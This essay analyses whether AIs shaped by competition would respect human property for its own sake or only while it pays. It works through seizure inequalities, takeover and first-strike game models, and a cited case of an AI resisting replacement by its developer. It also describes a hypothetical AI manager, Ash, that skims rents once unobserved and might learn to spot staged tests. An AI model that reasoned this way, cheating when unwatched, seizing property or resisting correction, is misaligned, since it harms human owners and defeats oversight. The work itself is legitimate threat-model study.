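# Instrumental and Terminal Obedience to Property Law in Agents Shaped by Competition

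## Two reasons to obey property law, and a future in which they could come apart

Property law settles who may use or sell a piece of land, a machine or a share in a company, and who must leave it alone. Owners depend on other agents obeying that law even when nobody is watching. An agent here is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a firm or an AI system. An agent can obey because taking other people's property would lead to prison, lost customers or some other setback, or because it values obeying the law. Philosophers, lawyers and economists have long argued about the difference between these two reasons, nearly always with people in mind.

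The economist Robin Hanson and others have described a future in which AIs do almost all productive work while humans live on what they own. In that future, AIs' motive for obeying property law could decide whether humans keep anything. If AIs respect property only because theft would leave them worse off, human ownership is safe for as long as that stays true, and AIs that do almost all the work might be able to change that. Competition will have helped shape these AIs, since someone will have chosen which of them to copy, train or hire. The questions are therefore which motive competition favours, and whether self-interested obedience would last once AIs could take human property with little loss or risk to themselves.

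### The counterfactual test

*Instrumental lawfulness* is obeying the law because it serves the agent's other goals, and only as long as it does. *Terminal lawfulness* is valuing obedience to the law for its own sake, so the agent obeys even when breaking the law would serve its other goals better. Both are dispositions, which are stable tendencies to act in a certain way, including in situations the agent has not yet met.

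To distinguish the two reasons, we can ask whether the agent would still obey if disobedience were profitable and unpunished. "Unpunished" here means free of any bad consequence for the agent, including non-legal ones. An agent with no fear of the courts may still obey because it fears losing its reputation, its trading partners, or the general security of property on which its own savings depend. Those reasons are all instrumental, so we must suppose that none of them applies. We must also suppose that the agent knows this, because an agent that suspects a trap has a selfish reason to behave.

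Suppose two AI systems, Ash and Birch, each manage a block of flats for a retired owner who never checks the accounts. Each collects $50,000 a month in rent and passes on the whole sum. An outside auditor checks every payment against the bank's records, and a manager that skims will lose a contract worth far more than it could take before the auditor noticed. Ash wants computing power and is honest because of the audit. Birch wants computing power just as much, but also puts weight on obeying the law. After ten years, their accounts are identical. Interviewing them would not help much to tell them apart, since Ash has every reason to give the same answers as Birch. Then the auditor goes out of business and nobody replaces it. Ash starts skimming the next month and Birch does not, because their motives had differed all along in a way that ten years of honest payments could not reveal.

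The legal scholar Robert Cooter (2006), in *The Intrinsic Value of Obeying a Law*, draws much the same distinction in terms of preferences. A person who intrinsically prefers to obey a law is willing to give something up to obey it, while a person who is indifferent to legal obligation obeys only when doing so secures something else. Birch might pass up $1,000 a month to obey the law but give in at $50,000, or might refuse any amount. Terminal lawfulness therefore varies in strength, and an agent with a weak form of it will act just like Ash if the gain from breaking the law is large enough.

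Terminal lawfulness also differs from caring about humans. A manager that cared about its owner would hand over the rent because the owner needs it, and would probably break the law to save the owner's life. A manager that cared about humans in general might rob a rich person to feed ten poor ones. Birch may not care about any humans. It would evict a penniless tenant on a court's order, and if a legislature cancelled the owner's title, lawfulness alone might give Birch no reason to object.

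### Five earlier versions of the distinction

This test is at least as old as Plato's *The Republic*. Glaucon, arguing a case he does not believe, imagines giving a just man and an unjust man each a ring of invisibility, like the one the shepherd Gyges used to take a kingdom. He predicts that both men would steal. Glaucon also sees the same difficulty that arises with Ash and Birch. A man known to be just receives honours and rewards, so nobody can tell whether he wants justice or the rewards.

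In the chapter "Of Other Laws of Nature" in *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes describes a "Foole" who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever he would benefit, especially if the gain would put him beyond the power of other men. Hobbes answers that nobody can survive without allies, and that allies would keep such a person only if they misjudged him. The philosopher David Gauthier later reworked this answer using agents who can partly read one another's characters.

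David Hume, in the *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), described a "sensible knave" who generally follows the rule of honesty but steals when theft would enrich him without much damage to society. Hume admitted that it is hard to find an answer that would satisfy the knave. On his account, honest people refrain from such thefts because their antipathy to treachery is too strong for profit to outweigh.

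In *The Path of the Law* (1897), Oliver Wendell Holmes advised anyone who wants to know only the law to look at it as a "bad man" would, caring only about material consequences. The bad man treats a legal duty as a prediction about what courts will do, and he sees little difference between a fine and a tax of the same amount.

H. L. A. Hart objected in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that Holmes had left out people who take what Hart called the internal point of view. According to the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro in *What Is the Internal Point of View?*, these people treat a rule as a standard for their own conduct and for criticising the conduct of others.

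Hart's account also helps distinguish lawfulness from habit. As Shapiro explains, people who share a rule treat it as a common standard, criticise those who break it, and regard that criticism as legitimate, whereas people who share a habit may not even notice that they have it. An AI might always have paid rents to owners only because no other payee ever appeared in its work. That would be a habit, and we couldn't predict what the AI would do with an account whose owner had died. Birch has a rule, so it can ask who the lawful heir is.

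Hart's internal point of view, though, is broader than terminal lawfulness. He let people accept a rule for any reason, including long-term self-interest, so even a judge who applies the law only to collect a salary can qualify. Cooter's version is narrower, as is that of the legal scholar Rebecca Stone, whose *Economic Analysis of Contract Law from the Internal Point of View* (2012) adds "internalizers", who are intrinsically motivated to comply, to the self-interested "externalizers" of standard economic models. The narrower notion is the one that matters to an owner. An agent that began obeying out of self-interest fails the counterfactual test if it would stop for the same reason, but passes if it no longer checks whether obedience serves its interests. It then has an *internalised rule*, one it follows as an end in itself without recalculating, and the owner of the flats has no reason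 to mind how the agent acquired it.

### Copied workers and retired humans

Few people can ever break the law without being punished, as the wearer of the ring of Gyges could. AIs might gain a similar power in a scenario that starts with software being easy to copy.

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) works through the economics of "uploads", software models of particular human brains that can do a person's job. Hanson later called them *ems*, short for "brain emulations". Suppose an upload who is a contract lawyer has no strong feelings about being copied, and someone offers to pay for a copy. The copy needs no childhood or law school, and it can also borrow the money for its hardware and repay the loan from its wages. If the lawyer thinks the copy's life would be worth living at the going wage, the lawyer agrees, and keeps agreeing to further copies until the wage has dropped to the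 least that would make such a life worthwhile. Other lawyers' objections to copying hardly matter, because a few willing uploads can fill the market, provided there are too many of them to collude to keep wages up. A large share of all contract lawyers then end up as copies of one person.

Competition then shapes values too. Capable uploads willing to work for very little multiply fastest, so their attitudes become the most common, and pay falls towards a *subsistence wage*, which barely covers the cost of keeping a worker running. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) estimates that once 1,000 scanned humans are competing for jobs and 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds are available, almost all wages fall to within about four times the cost of renting the hardware and its utilities.

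None of this depends on brain scanning in particular. Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, makes a related argument about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can replace human workers in every task. Barnett starts from a standard formula for an economy's output:

Y = A · Lᵃ · Kᵇ · Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1

Here L is labour (human and AI together), K is capital such as factories and roads, W is land, and A is the level of technology. In a competitive market the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, which is a · A · Lᵃ⁻¹ · Kᵇ · Wᶜ. People can build more AI workers and factories, but they can't make more land. If labour and capital both grow by a factor of m while land and technology stay fixed, the wage is multiplied by m⁻ᶜ, so it falls.

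Suppose c is 0.1 and labour and capital grow a thousandfold. By the same formula, the wage halves, while the rent an owner receives on each acre rises about 500 times. Better technology pushes wages up, and Barnett thinks it could keep them up for many years after such AI arrives. But technology presumably cannot improve forever, and an AI that costs less to power than a human costs to feed can underbid the human at wages on which the human would starve. Barnett guesses that there is about a one in three chance of human wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

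But wages are only one source of income. In this scenario humans live on *human holdings*, meaning the land, shares and other assets that humans still own once AIs do nearly all productive work. In *What the Future Holds*, the economist Bryan Caplan summarized Hanson's forecast as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". People stay well above subsistence, in keeping with the economist Julian Simon's optimism, while machines multiply until they earn only enough to subsist, as Thomas Malthus thought people would.

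The humans' comfort would depend on what they own. In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, Hanson (2016) describes an economy that doubles every month or so, with asset values growing about as fast, which would quickly make even a small investor rich. Humans without assets, insurance or charity could starve. Those with assets would face the danger of *seizure*, the taking of human holdings without the owners' consent, by force, fraud or a change in the law. Hanson argues that because people today rarely kill their retirees and take their things, there is a reasonable hope that ems would leave retired humans in peace.

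The strength of that claim seems about right. Today's retirees have votes and grown-up children, and they live under courts staffed by people who expect to grow old themselves. Humans among ems would have legal title to land and shares, but it is less clear what other protection they would have. Hanson expects them to have some allies, because retired ems would run slowly and would also be exposed to wars and revolutions in the em world. Still, by the arithmetic above, workers would live at bare subsistence alongside owners whose rents had multiplied, so an agent would have more to gain from breaking property law as the economy grew.

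### Law-abiding robots or robots with good values

Hanson had already concluded from this sort of picture in 2009 that humans should want robots to be law-abiding more than they should want robots to share human values. He was responding to two other opinions. His students, asked what sort of robots they would like, mostly wanted weak, short-lived ones of low status, and two dozen experts at a workshop mostly agreed that the important thing was to give robots the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed something, and suggested imagining that you had to leave your country and pick another. You would look for a place where your skills were in demand, the things you like were cheap, and the inhabitants kept theft and violence in check. You would hardly look for a nation of short, stupid and sickly people, and you probably would not choose by reading surveys of the inhabitants' values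 either.

On this view, while robots are roughly as capable as humans, humans are like emigrants looking for work. They should want capable partners who settle disputes by a law that both sides can accept. Once robots are vastly more capable, humans are more like people choosing a country to retire in. They have few skills left to sell and mainly need the locals to respect their savings. In a rich enough world, those savings should buy a comfortable place, however odd the locals' tastes. Hanson's safeguard is that robots should keep the peace with humans under the same law they use among themselves.

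This argument has considerable merit, because obeying the law requires much less than agreeing about what is good, and outsiders can check whether a company or a machine keeps a rule far more easily than they can check what it ultimately cares about. But it is unclear from the argument which kind of lawfulness humans need. Ash and Birch were equally law-abiding for ten years, though they obeyed for different reasons.

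The gap is small for an emigrant looking for work, because the locals benefit from keeping a productive newcomer. The retiree is a harder case, but real retirees abroad can count on the local police, their consulates, and the host country's wish to attract more people like them. These are instrumental reasons for leaving a foreigner's savings alone, and they are often sufficient. The comparison therefore supports the claim that instrumental lawfulness is enough while such reasons exist, but it relies on the disputed assumption that they would exist for humans among far more capable AIs.

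Hanson's advice depends on whether instrumental lawfulness is enough. If it is, humans can work on courts and contracts and stop worrying about what AIs value, as Hanson wanted. But if terminal lawfulness is needed, obedience to law is itself a value that somebody has to instil, so the choice between law and values mostly disappears. An engineer who can make a machine care about the law can presumably make it care about other things too. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, a later response to the philosopher David Chalmers, Hanson relies on an instrumental reason, the fear that breaking retirement contracts would unravel the wider practice of keeping contracts.

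### How competition could favour one motive over the other

*Selection* here means any process, biological or not, that copies, trains, hires or imitates agents with some dispositions more than agents with others. It can take three forms in this scenario, and each acts on what somebody can observe, usually behaviour.

In the first, markets determine which minds get copied. Lenders and investors decide who gets hardware, and in 1994 Hanson expected them to seek out the uploads most likely to repay. Over time, this should favour whatever values bring a line of copies the greatest long-term financial return. Uploads too shy to copy themselves would become a smaller share of the population, and so, eventually, would those that copied themselves for fun. Hanson suggested that lenders might refuse an upload if any other copy from the same family had deliberately defaulted, so one cheat who got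 caught could leave a million copies unable to borrow. This would not deter an Ash that cheats only where lenders cannot see. Copying also preserves dispositions far more faithfully than parenthood does. Hanson's later work projects trillions of uploads, most of them copies of fewer than a thousand people, so the real motives of a few hundred originals might determine why nearly all uploads obey property law.

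Training changes a mind, whereas a market selects among finished ones. Developers of present-day AI let a system attempt a task, score what it does, and adjust its internal parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The closest parallel in Hanson's 1994 essay is the use of crude techniques to alter uploads, together with the ability to rerun an experiment from an identical starting point. Hanson did not advocate this, but expected that someone would do it if it worked. Because of reruns, a trainer, unlike a lender, can put Ash in front of an unaudited account a thousand times and reward it only when it leaves the money alone. This might turn Ash into Birch, or it might just make Ash very good at recognising staged accounts.

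Firms also copy rivals that do well. Hanson expects an em economy to get rid of less productive organisations and practices faster than today's economy does, so imitation there could be quick. But firms would see a rival's profits without always knowing their source. If a property manager prospers because owners trust its scrupulous staff, its competitors may look for similar staff. If the profits come instead from staff who skim wherever no auditor looks, competitors may copy the firm's software, fees and hiring without learning where the money came from.

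## When obedience pays, and when it stops paying

An instrumentally lawful agent leaves other people's property alone for as long as it expects to lose by taking it. Economists have a standard way of working out when that is. The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that people commit an offence if they expect more utility from it than from spending their time and resources on something else. Utility here is a number for how well an outcome serves a person's goals. If Y is the gain from the offence, f the punishment in money terms and p the chance of conviction, the expected utility is

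EU = p · U(Y − f) + (1 − p) · U(Y)

On this view, criminals differ from other people in their benefits and costs, not necessarily in their motives. A law-abiding person whose benefits and costs changed in the same way would become a criminal too. That describes Ash, the property manager that started skimming rents when the auditor closed. Becker's model can also partly account for Birch, which went on paying, because it has a catch-all variable that includes a person's willingness to break the law. Becker remarks that more "law-abidingness", perhaps as a result of education, would reduce the number of offences.

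### The seizure inequality

The same reasoning gives a condition for seizure. An instrumentally lawful AI takes human holdings when

(1 − p)H > pF + T + D

H is what the holdings are worth to the AI, minus the resources it spends on the attempt. p is the chance that the attempt fails, and F is what the AI then loses, perhaps its own wealth or its existence. T is the value of the future trade with humans that it gives up. D is the damage to its own property, for instance because robbing humans makes everyone's ownership less secure. T and D count in full even if the attempt fails, since humans would presumably stop dealing with an agent that had tried to rob them. The formula assumes that the AI cares only about average results, not risk. A terminally lawful agent would have one more term on the right, for the weight it gives to obeying the law.

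Suppose H is 10 and F is 100. If one attempt in five fails, p is 0.2 and the expected gain is 0.8 × 10 = 8. The expected penalty is 0.2 × 100 = 20, so Ash leaves the holdings alone even if it has no trade with humans to lose and no property of its own to worry about. Suppose Ash's abilities then improve until only one attempt in a hundred fails. The expected gain rises to 9.9 and the expected penalty drops to 1. If trade with humans is also worth nothing to Ash, T is zero and the decision depends on D. Ash seizes the holdings unless D is at least 8.9.

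When T and D are both zero, the switch comes at p = H/(H + F), which is 1/11, or about 9%, in this example. Ash's goals are the same above and below that point.

Humans could make up for a low p with a harsher penalty, but only up to a point. Becker showed that for an offender who is indifferent to risk, only the product of p and F matters, so a penalty ten times as heavy makes up for a chance of punishment ten times as small. With nothing else to deter Ash, F would have to be 990 at p = 0.01 and 9,990 at p = 0.001. But an agent can't lose more than everything it has, including its future, while p can keep falling towards zero.

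The ratio of H to F may move in humans' favour. Hanson's *Caplan Audits Age of Em* (Overcoming Bias, 2016) estimates that the share of income under human control would slowly fall in an em economy. AIs' own wealth, which they might forfeit if a seizure failed, would then grow faster than the human wealth they could seize. If H is 1 and F is still 100, the switch comes at a p of just under 1%. This helps humans only against agents with a lot to lose, and only while the risk of a failed seizure is at least that high.

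Humans can do this calculation too. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models the situation as a game in which an AI either cooperates or fights, while humans either trust it or strike first. Trust and cooperation can last if the AI expects less from fighting than from peace. Otherwise, conflict is the only stable outcome, because humans who understand the AI's incentive would rather shut it down before it attacks. A fall in p could therefore start a fight before any AI has taken anything, as long as humans still think they can win.

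### What future trade with humans is worth

Salib, a legal scholar, and Goldstein, a philosopher, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that trade could remove this incentive to strike first. Under present law an AI is its developer's property. A developer whose AI shares 40% of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80%, and the AI has reason to resist because replacement would end its pursuit of the goals they don't share. Resistance gives humans reason to attack harder, which gives the AI more reason to resist. The paper models this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace. Threats of punishment add little because the AI already expects its owner to switch it off, so F in the inequality is close to zero.

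They propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue. A contract in which humans and AIs promised not to destroy each other would be worthless, since no court would survive a breach. But if humans sold an AI computing time in return for a cancer treatment and either side cheated, a court could still enforce the contract. Both sides gain from each deal and can keep making new ones, whereas they can fight a war to the finish only once. An AI with an income and a bank account also has something for a court to take away, so these rights would raise F as well as T.

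Suppose trade with humans is worth g a year to Ash, and Ash values a gain next year at δ times the same gain this year. Then T = g/(1 − δ). If g is 0.5 and δ is 0.95, T is 10, which is enough to protect the holdings even at p = 0.01, where seizure would otherwise bring a net gain of 8.9. Now suppose human labour loses a fifth of its value to Ash every year. T falls to 0.5/(1 − 0.95 × 0.8), or about 2.1, and D would have to be about 6.8 to make up the difference. T is too small because Ash expects the value of trade to decline, even though trade is worth as much this year as before.

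Salib accepts that expectations matter in this way, and told the podcaster Daniel Filan in *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025) that both sides need to think they could go on trading indefinitely. This raises the question of how long human labour will be worth buying.

Obedience may benefit an AI for longer than one might think. Salib and Goldstein point out that trade depends on comparative advantage, meaning who gives up least by doing a job, rather than on who does it best. In Salib's example, Alice is the best tax lawyer in the world and charges clients $2,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, while Betty, an ordinary tax preparer, would take an hour and charge $300. Alice should still hire Betty, because half an hour of Alice's time is worth $1,000. In the same way, an AI that valued discovering prime numbers above everything else might pay humans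 to sweep its server rooms so that it could use every chip to look for primes. The better it became at finding primes, the more it would lose by doing its own sweeping.

Filan raised two problems with this. Comparative advantage guarantees that some trade would benefit both sides, but not that humans could live on the wages. And a very advanced AI might rather do a job itself than take the trouble to explain it to a human. Salib granted that either problem could arise.

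The argument from comparative advantage is also weaker if workers can be copied. Alice's time is expensive because there is only one Alice. If she could run a copy of herself for $50 an hour, the copy would do the tax return for $25, and Betty would get the work only by accepting $25 for the hour. Chips and electricity would always be scarce to some degree, so the AI in Salib's example might still prefer to use them on primes. But if AI workers are as easy to copy as Hanson and Barnett expect, the cost of having an AI do a simple job falls towards the cost of running it. Comparative advantage therefore seems a good reason to expect T to shrink slowly, but not to expect it to stay large.

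Humans who no longer work would still have land and machines to rent out, but an AI that takes the land doesn't need to rent it any more. The use of the land is part of what the AI gains by taking it, so it belongs under H. Only what a thief can't take belongs under T, which mostly means people's labour and willing help. An exception is an AI that robs a single owner while everyone else stays rich, since it may lose the business of other humans who still have money to spend. If AIs took everything from everyone at once, they would already have whatever those customers could have paid them. A lone thief may thus give up more trade per dollar stolen than AIs acting together.

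The inequality compares seizing now with never seizing, but an agent can also trade for as long as human labour is useful and take the holdings afterwards. If p is falling in the meantime, it has even more reason to wait. T could keep such an agent peaceful for decades without protecting anyone afterwards. Salib hopes that humans would use those decades well, for example by granting AIs their rights on condition that they accept rules to slow down AI development. The extra time would be worth having, but humans would need to use it to find some other protection.

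### Robbing producers and robbing owners

The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, is more hopeful about what self-interest can do. Thompson imagines an AI that gives no weight to human welfare, then removes the humans' protections from the scenario one at a time. The AI wants zinc to make paperclips. Humans both own and mine the zinc, and their mining greatly affects the results.

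In the simplest version, humans can still punish the AI. The AI would rather steal unpunished than buy, and would rather buy than be punished for stealing. Humans punish theft only if doing so is less of a burden than tolerating the theft. The AI can work this out, so it buys if the threat of punishment is credible and steals if it isn't. People already tolerate some theft for this reason. Filan mentioned having a phone stolen in Britain and probably not pursuing the matter, because the trip back would cost more than the phone.

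Humans don't need to produce anything to punish AIs, and rich owners could pay for a lot of punishment. But Thompson's examples of punishment include fines, limits on electricity and computing power, and loss of internet access. If AIs do nearly all the work, they will run the courts, power stations and data centres needed to impose these. Owners would then need some AIs to punish others, and the threat would be credible only to the extent that those AIs had reason to carry it out.

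Thompson next supposes that the AI is too strong for any government but has equally strong rivals nearby. If it takes all the zinc, humans move some of their mining to the territory of a rival that steals less, and never return. It may therefore do better to skim. Let S be what the AI gets in a year by taking everything, M the smaller amount it gets by skimming, and s what it can still get each year after the miners have fled, with S greater than M and M greater than s. Skimming for ever is worth M/(1 − δ), while taking everything is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Rearranging, the AI skims when

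δ(S − s) ≥ S − M

The right side is the extra amount it could grab today. The left side is the yearly income it would lose by grabbing it, discounted because the loss starts next year. If S is 10, M is 4 and s is 1, it skims as long as δ is at least two thirds.

The same inequality applies when humans can't leave for a rival AI, either because there are no rivals or because the rivals collude. Here s is low because people who have lost everything have little reason to mine more zinc. A patient AI would tax them lightly enough to keep them working. Thompson says such an AI has an encompassing interest in human output, following the economist Mancur Olson's work on autocrats. An AI with backups has no natural lifespan, so Thompson expects it to be patient and thinks it might commit to a fixed tax schedule to encourage more mining. An AI that enslaved humans would have a similar reason to feed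 them and keep them healthy.

Both results depend on s being small, which is reasonable for miners. But suppose the humans are retired and own land that brings in 10 a year whoever holds the title. An AI that takes the land gets 10 in the first year and every year after. Then s equals S, so the left side of the inequality is zero while the right side is still 6, and no amount of patience makes skimming the better choice. A patient AI would gain more from the theft than an impatient one, because it puts more weight on the later rents. The AI's patience therefore doesn't protect humans who own property but don't produce, although Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires an impatient AI as well as no credible punishment and no escape.

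Thompson recognises that the AI must want what humans make. In a footnote, Thompson appeals to comparative advantage, with the AI leaving zinc to humans so that it can work on nanomachines or interstellar travel. But this means that both the encompassing interest and T disappear if human labour loses its value.

Owners can protect some of their property by moving it. They can't move land or mines, but after seeing a neighbour lose everything, they could send money or movable machines to a rival's territory. An AI that wanted all their savings would have to act quickly or make a deal with its rivals.

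In Thompson's final case the AI has only one opportunity to take anything, so it has no future income to protect. Humans can respond by mining only as much as they need. The AI can't steal zinc that nobody has mined, so if it wants more it has to pay in advance. It will pay when β ≥ I/E, where E is the value of trade to the AI, I is what it gets by ignoring humans, and β is the discount factor it applies to zinc that arrives later. If trade is worth 5 and ignoring humans is worth 4, β must be at least 0.8. Thompson adapts this from the economist Peter Leeson's model of banditry in west central Africa before colonial rule.

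This argument is ingenious, but it applies only to wealth that doesn't exist yet. Land, shares and factories already exist, and retired owners have no future work to withhold. They could perhaps threaten to wreck their factories, which would reduce H, but land is hard to destroy.

Thompson also briefly suggests that an AI that needs nothing from humans would have little reason to steal, though it might cause pollution or other harm that humans might pay it to stop. That seems right for an AI with no use for human property. But an AI that doesn't need human labour may still want land and energy, and if it could safely take humans' money, it would have no reason to stop the harm in exchange for payment. Thompson's model therefore gives good reason to think that a powerful, selfish AI would spare productive humans, but much weaker reason to think that it would spare retired ones.

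### Agents close to ruin

Ems on a subsistence wage would have much less to lose than the AI in these examples, so their F has a low ceiling. An em that can't pay for its hardware and expects deletion next week loses very little if a court deletes it today. Its D would also be close to zero, since it has no property to damage. If F, T and D are all zero and H is 10, robbery makes sense even when nine attempts out of ten fail, because the expected gain is 1.

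De Courson and Nettle (2021), in *Why do inequality and deprivation produce high crime and low trust?*, model agents with a "desperation threshold", a level of resources below which it is disastrous to fall. At each step an agent can work alone and break even, cooperate with others for a small gain, or try to steal from a cooperating group. A thief gains 5 units two times in three and loses 10 the rest of the time, so theft gains nothing on average. An agent that ends a step with less than zero units receives an additional penalty.

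Under these conditions, agents well above the threshold never steal, but those near or below it do. An agent at −3, for example, can't get back above zero in one step by honest work, but a successful theft takes it to 2. A failed theft takes it to −13, though it would have incurred the penalty for being below zero anyway. Doubling the fine to 20 made theft lose about 3.3 units on average but hardly changed the best choice for desperate agents. Raising the chance of punishment to 90% had a somewhat larger effect, but theft was still the best choice for the poorest. In simulated populations of 500 agents, very harsh fines sometimes led to more crime, because one failed theft left an agent so far below the threshold that it had to keep stealing.

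When de Courson and Nettle made punishment so light or so unlikely that theft was profitable on average, the richest agents stole too, because they could absorb the fine. Only those in the middle held back. If this carries over to AIs, light and unlikely punishment for seizing property would tempt those that could easily absorb a failed attempt, while a subsistence wage would tempt many of the others even if punishment were severe and likely.

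People behave roughly as the model predicts. *Desperation and inequality increase stealing* (Radkani, Holton and colleagues, 2023) reports four online experiments with about 1,000 British and American adults, who played for points and lost money for every round they spent below a set line. In the third experiment, being below the line multiplied the odds of stealing by 3.3, although thieves lost points on average. When the line carried no penalty, being below it made no difference. The model also implies that players below the line should ignore the size of the fine. Players seemed to steal somewhat less when the fine was larger, though the data were also compatible with no effect.

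Evidence from outside such games is thinner. In *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking*, De Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2025) asked 472 French and British adults to choose between sure sums and an even chance of winning €800. People gambled less the less secure they felt about their homes, jobs and finances, but the least secure gambled more again. The pattern did not appear when the researchers used income and household bills instead of people's own sense of security. The gambles were also hypothetical, and none involved stealing.

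Ems would be copies of people, so they might well react to ruin as people do. Other AIs would do so only if running out of money threatened something they wanted, which it does not do for a model whose developer pays for the electricity. Desperate agents would also struggle to seize all human holdings, which would take allies and equipment. They would be more likely to cheat single owners, as Ash did, or to join a seizure that others had organised. If lenders punished a whole family of copies for one default, as Hanson suggested, this would restore some of F, as long as each copy cares what happens to the rest.

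### A small risk repeated a hundred times

Even if nearly every generation of ems had good reason to leave humans alone, there might be a great many generations. Bryan Caplan made this objection in a 2016 exchange with Hanson about *The Age of Em*. Ems would run so much faster than human brains that they would live through millennia in one human year. So even if each generation had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, Caplan argued, the chance per human year would be around 40%. Caplan doesn't give the number of generations, but 100 of them produce about the right answer:

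1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

The risk depends a good deal on the number of generations. If ems lived through 1,000 years in each human year, and a generation lasted 25 years, there would be 40 generations and the risk would be 18%, which is still alarming for a single human year.

The calculation also assumes that the risk in each generation is independent of the others. Suppose instead that there is a 95% chance that em society is stable, with no risk at all, and a 5% chance that it is dangerous, with a 10% risk in every generation. The risk in the first generation is again 0.5%. But the total over 100 generations is only about 5%, because ems would rob humans only if their society were the dangerous kind, and in that case they would almost certainly do so within 100 generations. Something like this is plausible for ems, because copying would give each generation much the same motives as the one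 before. If those motives included terminal lawfulness, ten generations without robbery would be good evidence that the next ninety would be safe too.

Caplan also assumes that the risk stays constant. If it began at 0.5% and halved with each generation, the total would never go much above 1%. If it grew by 3% of its current value per generation, the total after 100 generations would be about 96%. For instrumentally lawful ems, a rising risk looks more likely, because p and T will probably both fall as technology improves, and because ems that think a thousand times faster than humans could finish a seizure before human officials could meet. A growing gap between AIs' wealth and humans' would tend to lower the risk. The 40% figure is therefore best treated as an illustration of how a seemingly negligible risk per generation can add up, rather than as an estimate.

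Hanson did not dispute the arithmetic. He replied in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em* (2016) that the book had offered "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee, and that the whole em era might last only a year or two, after which he could say little about what would happen. Caplan, unsatisfied, asked whether the argument was wrong and, if so, why. After they debated that October, Caplan reported on Econlib (2016) that Hanson saw a 30% chance of ems exterminating mankind within a year of their creation. Hanson commented underneath that he had meant at most 30%, which even as an upper limit is a large risk for people planning their retirement.

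In an earlier Econlib post, from June 2016, Caplan himself was much more optimistic. He predicted that AIs with a robot-like psychology would leave humans in charge of politics and business, and that only human-like ems would probably do terrible things. Another Econlib post, from July, compares ems to farm animals bred for docility and argues that there is little reason to fear an organised rebellion. On this view, humans are safe because they have picked workers that never calculate whether to rob them. Docility differs from terminal lawfulness, though, because a docile em would presumably rob other people if its owner told it to.

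Hanson doubts that competition would produce such workers, because the most productive people today are not remotely robot-like. If he is right, humans would need another source of protection. *The Age of Em* suggests that ems may be reluctant to expropriate humans if both rely on the same legal, financial and political systems, and if many ems keep direct social ties to humans. Apart from the social ties, this is a claim about D, because an em that robbed humans would damage the system that protects its own savings.

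## Would taking human property make AI property unsafe?

D, the damage that robbers do to their own property, may be the only term in the seizure inequality that still protects humans who no longer work and can't punish anyone. The size of D depends on how other owners react to the robbery.

The *precedent effect* is the loss of owners' confidence that they will keep their property after someone robs another group of owners. Suppose a coalition of AIs takes everything humans own. Other owners see that the law did not prevent it and think they are more likely to be next. They hire guards, hide what they can, and put less money into factories and research that would take ten years to pay off. Some work less, since they may not keep what they earn. Output falls, so the robbers find less to buy, and their loot is worth less to them because someone may steal it from them.

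A small added risk can cancel out a large theft. Take an asset that pays 1 a year for ever, and an owner who values next year's income at 95% of this year's. The asset is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. If there is also a chance q each year that someone takes it, it is worth

1/(1 − 0.95(1 − q))

which comes to about 16.8 when q is 1%. Now suppose that humans own a tenth of everything, and that AIs can take it without risk or expense and share it out in proportion to what each already has. Every AI's wealth rises by a ninth. But if the theft adds 0.6 percentage points to the yearly chance that an AI loses everything, its gain is gone. If humans own only a hundredth, an added risk of about one in 1,900 a year is enough.

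So a little worry about their own property would be enough to make AIs leave humans alone, and the amount needed would fall as the human share of wealth shrank. But the theft itself has to cause the worry. If AIs expect to be exactly as safe afterwards, q doesn't change and D is zero. The calculation also includes only what each AI could lose as a victim. An AI that expected to be among the robbers next time would also count what it could gain, so the precedent should deter weak AIs more than the strongest ones.

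### Why 49 states leave Alaska alone

*The case for AI property rights*, by Guive Assadi, gives the fullest argument that D would be large. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells AI labs simulated tasks for training models. The argument starts with Alaska, where property not owned by the federal government is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could seize this property and divide it among themselves. That would be illegal, but 49 states are enough to amend the Constitution, and they would easily win a war. Other Americans care about Alaskans to some extent, but Assadi thinks they hold back mainly because a seizure would make everyone else realise they could be next, and the economy would collapse.

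It is hard to say how much of the restraint this explains, since most Americans have presumably never thought about robbing Alaska. Alaskans and other Americans are also very alike. In the interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Filan remarked that anyone in the other 49 states is in much the same position as an Alaskan. An AI might not feel that its position is so similar to a retired human's.

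Assadi's historical evidence is War Communism, the Bolsheviks' policy from 1918 to 1921. They nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned peasants' crops, suppressed private trade and took steps towards abolishing money. According to the figures Assadi gave Filan, industrial output fell by 80%, urban wages by about two thirds and the grain harvest by 40%, while Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60% of their people. Lenin abandoned the policy within a few years.

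Russia was also fighting a civil war just after a world war, so the seizures can't explain the whole collapse. More importantly, the Bolsheviks took grain from the people who grew it, and a peasant who has just lost a harvest has an obvious reason to sow less, even if he never thinks about precedent. A closer parallel would be a government that took everything from people who produced nothing, promised to leave the producers alone, and saw them stop investing anyway. War Communism is good evidence of the damage when everyone's property is at risk, but it doesn't show whether robbing idle owners would create that risk.

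Assadi also argues that respect for property doesn't depend on instincts that AIs would lack. Among hunter-gatherers, according to the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, a successful hunter practically has to hand over the kill, and the group may ridicule, shun or eventually murder one who refuses. People lived like this for most of human history. On Assadi's account, secure property came later, as a *focal point*, an arrangement that people settle on because each expects the others to. Drivers keep to the same side of the road for a similar reason, and they don't need to like each other or trade with each other to do so. Assadi differs here from Salib and Goldstein, whose case for AI rights relies on AIs wanting to buy human labour.

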